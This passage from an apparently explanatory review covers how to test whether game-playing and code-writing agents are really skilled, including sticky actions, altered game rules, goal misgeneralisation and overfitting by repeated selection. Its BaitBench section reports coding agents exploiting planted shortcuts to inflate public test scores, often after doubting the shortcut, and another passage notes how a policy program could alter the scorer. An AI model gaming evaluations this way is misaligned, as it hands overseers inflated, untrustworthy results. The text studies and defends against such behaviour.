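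The search for probes had a milder problem, in that some of its early progress came from random variation between evaluations. It tried about 2,500 designs. If all of them were equally good and each received one score with normally distributed noise, the best score would be about 3.5 standard deviations above the average. With 20 programs, as in many of the Atari runs, it would be about 1.9. Averaging four evaluations of each program would halve both figures. Kramár and colleagues likewise evaluated each design with several random seeds.

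The search reduced test error from 3.53% for the starting design to 2.53% for the final one, a smaller gain than the scores during the search had suggested. The researchers recommend starting with a short run, comparing its results on measures that the search does not optimise, repairing the evaluator, and only then running a longer search.

### How often do agents take a planted shortcut?

These incidents don't show how often cheating happens. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured the frequency by planting shortcuts in three data-analysis tasks. A coding agent had to write a prediction program and improve its score on a public test set. The researchers then scored the program on a hidden set with the shortcut removed.

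In one task, the data came from a number of users or devices, which the researchers call entities. The value to predict for an example with features $x$ from entity $e$ was

$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise}.$$

A program can learn the first term from the features, but not the offset $b_e$, which is unrelated to them. Because the same entities appear in the training data and the public test set, a program can average an entity's past values and get both terms almost right. These averages are useless on the hidden set, which contains only new entities. Another task had near-copies of the test examples in the training data. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so a program's expected accuracy without cheating was at most 50%.

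Each of seven agents attempted 180 tasks, half of them with an added rule warning against such shortcuts. Two language models judged whether each final program was a hack. The table shows the average percentage of runs they classified as hacks.

| Agent | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8 | 62.8 |
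| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| Overall | 60.2 | 54.0 |

The hacking rate across both conditions was 57.1%. The rule lowered it by only 6.2 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of that drop. Kimi K2.5 appears to hack much less often than the others, but more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. In the runs that did, its rate was 46.8%. Both judges were also among the models tested, so Prasad and colleagues repeated the judging with a third model from a different family, which classified 59.5% of the runs as hacks.

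Whether the rate without the rule is evidence of hacking is open to dispute. The agents' instructions included the line "The goal is simple: get the lowest rmse", a standard measure of prediction error. They prohibited using the test labels but not an entity's past values, and a sample log listed averaging by group as an ordinary experiment. An agent could reasonably have concluded that the public score was the goal. This ambiguity matters most in the task with repeated entities, where the rate was highest, at 82.5%, compared with 16.3% in the coin-flip task. The 54.0% rate with the rule is better evidence of hacking, because those agents had been explicitly warned.

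Many of the agents also appeared to recognise what they were doing. Another model reviewed the runs that both judges had classified as hacks. For six of the seven agents, it found signs of awareness in at least 88% of these runs. The signs ranged from describing the shortcut as a successful method to doubting its validity, so they don't always show that an agent knew it was cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned the shortcut but submitted the program anyway in 34.7% of its hacked runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 1.1%.

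Asking the agents to assess the validity of each experiment didn't help either, as the rate was 56.3% with this request and 55.6% without it. Comparing public and hidden scores was much more informative. In the two tasks with numerical predictions, the median gap between public and hidden error was 1.005 for the hacked programs and 0.012 for the rest. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so the gap shows the size of the difference but doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. A designer can calculate this gap without knowing an agent's intentions.

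### Why a game-playing policy has fewer ways to cheat

Whether a proxy is hackable depends on which policies are available to the agent. An agent that can only return joystick actions can still circle for targets, exploit a bug or sacrifice lives, but it can't change the score after the game has calculated it. An agent that can write to the scorer's files can raise the proxy to any number without playing better. Even read access can be enough. The BaitBench agents were not allowed to change their evaluator, but they found shortcuts in the data.

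A policy written as a program falls between these cases. The Pong agent's functions are supposed to take an observation and return a number. But an ordinary Python function can also open files, and if it runs in the same process as the game, it may be able to change the game's variables. Describing what the function should return does not prevent this, just as comments did not protect the locked code in the cache study. A stronger design runs the policy in a separate, restricted process that receives observations and sends back action codes. The game's process keeps the score and passes the optimiser only a copy.

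An optimiser's opportunities to cheat also depend on what it can access and run. The language model in the Trace experiments only returned new code for a few functions, so it had far fewer opportunities than Weng's Codex agent, which could run its own experiments. Weng prohibited Codex from reading the game's source code, but a written rule had so little effect in BaitBench that a designer would do better to make the source code inaccessible to the agent.

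Kuang et al., Nie et al. and Ahmed et al. report no reward hacking in their Atari agents. The printed code for some of these agents contains nothing that interacts with the scorer.

The absence of reported hacks is weaker evidence about the method in general. These studies used the score as the goal, so an odd way of earning points would not have counted as a hack. Their searches were also short. In Q\*bert, one of the games that Nie and colleagues used, an agent has to complete the first level before it can trigger the bug, and 30 rewrites may not be enough to get there. Nie and colleagues compared short and long records over 80 runs. Even if someone had inspected all 80 and found no hacks, hacks could still occur in nearly 4% of runs, by the usual 95% confidence limit.

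A researcher could test for tampering by saving the sequence of actions and replaying it in a clean copy of the game. Kuang and Nie both switched off the random repetition of actions, so with the same starting state, the replay should give exactly the same score. A mismatch would mean something other than the recorded actions had affected the result. Comparing scores would not expose a bug like the one in Q\*bert, because the clean copy would contain it too, but a person watching the replay would see the cubes blinking.

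## Which high-scoring strategies fail when the game changes?

In a deterministic game, which can be replayed exactly, an agent can score highly by repeating a sequence of actions that worked once, whatever is on the screen. Such an agent earns its points within the rules, but its strategy is brittle. Other agents are brittle because they respond to the wrong thing on the screen.

### The Brute and sticky actions

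*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) uses an algorithm called the Brute to show how far memorisation can go. The Brute stores the games it has played as a tree, where each branching point is one exact history of actions and screens. Because the game is deterministic, an action taken after the same history always has the same result, so the Brute needs to try it only once. It works backwards from the ends of the tree to find the best path so far, then follows that path again, occasionally trying a random action to look for a better one. It never learns that similar screens call for similar actions, yet in an earlier comparison cited in the paper, it outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

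To tell memorisation from skill, the researchers proposed sticky actions. On each frame, the software executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1 - \varsigma \\ \text{the previous action} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's choice and $\varsigma$ is usually 0.25. The disturbance is small. A new action starts a third of a frame late on average, and if each choice lasts four frames, the chance that it never takes effect is $0.25^4$, or 0.4%. An agent that looks at the screen can correct for the delay at its next step. A memorised sequence can't, and the delays add up. If the sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is $0.75^{20}$, about 0.3%.

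Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN with and without sticky actions. The table shows average scores over the last 100 games of training.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
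| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic version of Space Invaders, the Brute scores twice as high as DQN. With sticky actions, the Brute loses 90% of its score, while DQN's hardly changes. Both algorithms trained under the same conditions in which they were scored, so the experiment shows that the Brute can't learn the game with sticky actions. It doesn't test whether a policy learned in the deterministic version fails when sticky actions are added.

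In an experiment that Machado and colleagues reprint, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) found that networks evolved in deterministic games did much worse when the games included mild randomness. Networks evolved with some randomness held up better but scored lower in the deterministic games, so choosing between the two by deterministic score would have favoured the more brittle networks.

Other ways of adding randomness have drawbacks. Starting each game with a random number of idle steps changes only the first state, so methods like the Brute still do well, and in Freeway the idle steps have no effect. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones is harsher, because one wrong jump in Q\*bert can take the player off the pyramid. Sticky actions usually lower scores somewhat too. But in tests of sticky actions with *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning, Rainbow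 still outscored DQN, the algorithm it improves on.

The code-writing experiments did not test for this weakness. Like Kuang, Nie and their colleagues, Weng turned sticky actions off, at least for the searches over 57 games. The 86-move route through Montezuma's Revenge is a memorised sequence, so it would almost certainly fail with sticky actions on. The Pong and Breakout programs would probably score nearly as well, because they recalculate their target at every step. Running the printed programs with sticky actions would be an easy way to check both predictions.

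Determinism can also make repeated evaluation worthless. If a program makes no random choices and every game starts the same way, ten evaluation games will be identical. Determinism can even cause failures that a noisier game would not have. When Weng's Breakout agent got stuck in a loop at 387 points, a few delayed paddle movements would have changed where the ball met the paddle, and might have broken the loop without a special rule.

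### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

The computer opponent in Pong moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent that follows the opponent's paddle will make nearly the same moves and earn nearly the same reward as one that follows the ball, so training does little to favour following the ball.

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) raised the possibility that Pong agents use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. In a custom version of the game, some agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball, and others against one that tracked it only as it approached and otherwise moved at random. The agents facing the constant tracker learned a significantly better policy. This is surprising because a constant tracker should be harder to beat, but it could be explained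 if the agents also used its paddle to locate the ball.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made the opponent in Pong invisible while it went on playing. Neural agents that had scored highly in the normal game now failed to catch the ball, although it was still visible. Importance maps, a common diagnostic tool that highlights the parts of the screen that most affect a network's choice, had not revealed the problem. They had marked the ball and both paddles, as one would hope, but they show only where a network gets its information, not how it uses it.

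The researchers' own agents compute a list of readable quantities, such as the distance between two objects, and then choose an action with a decision tree. A person can delete items from the list. Deleting the relation to the opponent's paddle corrected the fault, because the agent then had to use the ball. A designer of a code policy can do the same by leaving the opponent out of the observation.

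The finished Pong program of Kuang and colleagues received the opponent's position at every step, but its code never reads it, so hiding the opponent would not change the program's actions. This is at least partly because the documentation included an instruction to predict the ball's path. An optimiser without that instruction might have produced a program that relied on the opponent's paddle, as the neural networks did.

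### Agents that fail at easier games

A lower score in a changed game proves little if the change made the game harder. The HackAtari project therefore concentrates on changes that should make games easier or leave their difficulty unchanged. Atari's source code is not public, so the software overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs. In Pong, for example, it creates a "lazy" opponent by repeatedly resetting the opponent's height to its previous value while the ball is heading for the agent. The first version, *HackAtari* (2024), had 50 variations of 16 games, and by 2025 there were more than 224 variations of over 33 games. In one variation of Freeway the cars stand still, and in one variation of Space Invaders the shields move sideways by one to three pixels.

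Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran trained agents on about 30 of these variations across 17 games. Every type of agent lost a significant share of its score. The researchers then compared agents with people on 15 games, using one variation of each. About 130 people each played a single game. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played the variation for 15.

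People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, and in 11 of them by a wide margin. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation was a new maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard neural methods, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15. The agents had trained with a sticky-action probability of 0.25, so sticky actions do not protect against this kind of brittleness. Sticky actions disrupt memorised sequences, but an agent that follows a misleading cue can do so just as well when its actions sometimes arrive late.

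People had two advantages in this comparison. They could learn during their 15 minutes with the variation, whereas the agents' networks were frozen, and they always played the variation last, after the most practice. The researchers also picked these 15 variations because most agents did badly on them and people seemed likely to cope. The figure of 10 in 15 therefore doesn't estimate how often an arbitrary simplification makes an agent fail, but it does show that such failures are easy to find in many games and with several learning methods.

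Agents that receive a list of objects instead of the screen did somewhat better. Colour changes barely affected them, and the decision-tree agents of Delfosse and colleagues had the smallest overall loss, about 20%. But most rule changes still caused large drops. The code-writing experiments use the same kind of object list, so their programs should withstand cosmetic changes but not much more.

### When the reward is right and the learned goal is wrong

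In 2022, Langosco and colleagues gave the name goal misgeneralisation to failures in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still jumped skilfully over the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

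CoinRun's reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. The fault was in the training levels, where running right also led to the coin. The designer has to change those levels so that the two no longer coincide, and a new reward would not help. In reward hacking, the fault is in the reward itself. In Kangaroo, a mother has to climb to her captured child, but the game also awards points for punching enemies, and Blüml and colleagues note that agents put fighting ahead of the rescue. To correct this, the designer has to change the reward.

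CoinRun also shows that varied training levels alone are not enough to make a strategy work when the game changes. The agent trained on many randomly generated layouts, but the coin was at the end of the level in all of them.

The Pong agent fits this category less clearly. Delfosse and colleagues describe the fault as goal misalignment, but an agent that can't catch the ball once its opponent disappears may have lost the information it needs, which is a failure of ability. The lazy opponent is a better test, because its paddle stays visible but stops tracking the incoming ball. An agent whose learned goal is to match the opponent's paddle would move smoothly to the wrong height and wait there. One that only needs the opponent to locate the ball might move erratically. The score would fall in both cases, so a researcher would have to look at where the paddle went to tell them apart.

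### Flappy Bird with different physics

Ahmed and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether programs written by a language model still work when a game's rules change. They used Flappy Bird, in which a bird falls under gravity, rises when the player makes it flap, and has to pass through gaps between pipes. The model wrote controllers for the normal game only. The researchers then tested three of them, one from each run, under eight changes to gravity, air resistance, flap strength, pipe speed and gap size. A controller succeeded if it survived for 20,000 steps.

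All three controllers succeeded without adjustment under stronger gravity, gravity that increased partway through the game, air resistance that grew with speed, and a narrower gap. The other four changes caused five failures, counting each controller separately. The researchers then kept each failed controller's code but retuned its numerical constants using results from the changed game. This fixed three of the five failures. The other two, both under reversed gravity, improved but still failed.

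The printed controller helps explain both results. It finds the edges of the next gap from the pipes on the screen and sets a safety margin of a quarter of the gap's height or 20 pixels, whichever is larger, so the margin usually shrinks when the gap does. The program also contains several checks on the bird's speed, but most of them don't change what it does. It essentially flaps when the bird is too low and otherwise does nothing, apart from some extra caution near the top of the screen. The program has no number for the strength of gravity that would become wrong when gravity increases.

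A rule that flaps when the bird is too low fails if gravity is reversed, because the bird falls upwards and has to flap when it is too high. Searching over the rule's constants can't fix this, since it can move the threshold but can't change "greater than" to "less than".

The test has some limits. It counts survival to the cap as full success, so a controller that flies through the middle of every gap scores the same as one that nearly crashes each time. It doesn't compare the programs with neural networks under the same changes, so it can't show that code transfers better. The three rescues are examples of adaptation, since the search used feedback from the new game.

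### Which numbers in the Pong and Breakout programs would break?

The finished programs of Kuang and colleagues contain many fixed coordinates. Reading the code shows which of them matter.

| Fixed number | What the program uses it for | Rule change that would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, $x = 140$ | where the ball reaches the agent's paddle | moving the paddle towards the centre |
| Pong, $y = 30$ and $190$ | where the ball bounces | a narrower court |
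| Breakout, $x = 9$ and $152$ | where the ball bounces | moving a side wall |
| Breakout, $y = 189$ | the height of the paddle | raising the paddle |
| Breakout, offset of 3 pixels | where on the paddle to hit the ball | a much smaller paddle |
| Breakout, $y = 57$ to $87$ | choosing which colour of brick to look up | none |

Lowering the whole wall by 20 pixels would not affect the search in the last row of the table. The program goes through the heights of the six rows of bricks only to pick the name of a colour, then reads where the bricks of that colour are from the observation.

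The program performs worst when it assumes the wrong horizontal position for the paddle. In the earlier Pong example, the ball is at $x = 80$ and $y = 100$, moving 4 pixels right and 8 down per step. If the paddle is now at $x = 120$, the ball arrives there after 10 steps, at $y = 180$, before it reaches the bottom wall. The program still calculates for $x = 140$, where the ball would be at $y = 160$ after a bounce, so the paddle waits 20 pixels too high. The paddle is only about 15 pixels tall, so it misses. The prediction stays at 160 as the ball approaches, so the agent never corrects the paddle's position.

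A misplaced wall does less harm. If the bottom wall moves up from $y = 190$ to $y = 180$ and the paddle's horizontal position stays at $x = 140$, the ball will arrive at $y = 140$ instead of the predicted $y = 160$. But the program recalculates at every step, so its forecast is correct once the ball has bounced. It then has 5 steps to move the paddle 20 pixels.

Ahmed and colleagues' cruder Pong controller contains no coordinates for walls or paddles, so neither of these changes would invalidate any of its numbers. The researchers had advised the model in the prompt to use relative positions rather than absolute ones, but its Flappy Bird controller still has fixed height limits at 80, 100, 280 and 500 pixels.

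The more accurate program could be made more robust without losing accuracy. The observation already lists the paddle's horizontal position, so replacing 140 with that value would fix the program's worst weakness. The walls are harder to handle because the object list leaves them out and a policy without memory can't work out their position during play. A designer who expects the walls to move has to supply their positions as inputs.

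### Overfitting by repeated selection

The highest-scoring of many versions owes part of its lead to luck, and a simple model shows how large that part can be. Suppose that true average scores vary between programs with standard deviation $\sigma_S$, that luck varies a single game's score with standard deviation $\sigma_L$, and that both are normally distributed. If the programs average $m$ and one of them scores $X$, its expected true average is

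$$m + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_L^2}\,(X - m).$$

With invented Space Invaders figures of $m = 700$, $\sigma_S = 200$ and $\sigma_L = 300$, a program that scores 1,200 in one game has an expected average of about 854. If it had averaged 1,200 over ten games, the estimate would be about 1,108.

Published scores can be inflated in this way. Ahmed and colleagues take the best episode of each run and report the median of three runs, so a controller's reported score comes from the same episode that was used to select it. Machado and colleagues warn that the best score in training is a biased estimate and recommend a second, independent evaluation.

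In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve programs for a three-a-side game of capture the flag, in which boats try to bring home the other team's flag. In preliminary tests, scores from three games per opponent had a rank correlation of 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games, so selecting programs on three games was not much better than choosing at random. When the researchers removed the longer evaluations from their method, its combined score fell from 0.521 to 0.385, although they ran each version only once.

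Playing more games reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't help if selection favours programs that suit the particular test. Li and colleagues checked for this by holding back five opponents. The table shows win rates for programs that the same language model evolved under two methods. ShinkaEvolve, an existing method, always used the same opponents. The researchers' own method, FAMOU, added its strongest programs to the pool of opponents and gave more weight to whichever opponent was hardest to beat.

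| Method | Opponents used in selection | New opponents |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.780 | 0.342 |
| FAMOU | 0.743 | 0.617 |

ShinkaEvolve did slightly better than FAMOU against the opponents used in selection, but its performance dropped more than three times as much against new opponents. The new opponents may have been harder, but both methods faced the same ones. FAMOU used more computing, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better with the same amount of computing.

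Nie and colleagues report a similar problem on the Spaceship Titanic task, where the optimiser repeatedly rewrote a program that trained a prediction model. In one run, later versions of the program fitted the available data better but generalised worse, even though each version trained its model from scratch. Nie and colleagues call this meta-overfitting because the overfitting occurs across the sequence of rewrites. This is only one run, and the task is not a game, but the Atari optimisers also chose each rewrite in response to earlier scores.

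### How to test for skill

A designer should freeze the program before testing it, and should not use the results to choose between versions. Otherwise the test becomes another round of selection. Five checks cover most of the failures above.

1. **Fresh seeds.** Play the program in at least 30 games that it has not met before, and report the average and the spread. This removes the luck of a single high score and exposes programs that suit only one random world. First confirm that the games really differ, because in a deterministic Atari game a new seed may change nothing. Fresh games also miss any misleading regularity that they share, such as a coin that is always on the right.

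2. **Sticky actions.** Repeat the games with $\varsigma = 0.25$. A collapse points to a memorised sequence. A modest loss is normal, since some games punish any delay. An agent that follows the opponent's paddle will pass.

3. **Altered rules.** Change one thing at a time and start with changes that make the game easier, so that difficulty can't explain a drop. For Pong, freeze or hide the opponent, then move the paddle or a wall. This catches wrong cues and fixed coordinates, but only those that the designer thought to disturb. A failure also needs interpreting, because a program for normal gravity isn't defective just because it can't fly upside down. Run a random player on each variation as well, since its score may change too.

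4. **Behaviour besides the score.** Decide in advance what good play should look like and measure it. In Breakout, that could be bricks broken, balls missed and steps since the last brick. In Pong with a lazy opponent, record whether the agent's paddle ends up nearer the ball's height or the opponent's. These measures can reveal reward hacking, but they miss whatever the designer forgot to measure, and an optimiser can exploit them if they become part of its feedback.

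5. **Reading the code.** Look for inputs that the program ignores, fixed coordinates, long tables of actions and any access to files. This can reveal weaknesses that no test happened to trigger. It takes longer as programs grow and isn't possible with a neural network. The reader also has to follow the code rather than its comments, which in the Breakout programs promise more tunnelling than the code delivers.

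The four hypothetical Breakout agents described at the outset show why one check isn't enough. These are the results one would expect:

| Check | Predicts where the ball will land | Returns every ball but is stuck in a loop | Never serves and collects a bonus for unspent lives | Follows a memorised table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different starting positions | score holds | score may vary | score holds | score collapses |
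| Sticky actions | small loss | score may rise as the loop breaks | score holds | score collapses |
| Slightly faster ball | small loss | score may vary | score holds | score collapses |
| Bricks broken | many | none after a certain point | none | many in the original game |
| Code | calculates the landing point | no response to a stalled score | no serve | a long list of positions |

The agent that never serves the ball has the steadiest score of the four, because changing the ball's speed can't affect that score. A designer who ran only the first three checks would therefore rate this agent the most robust.
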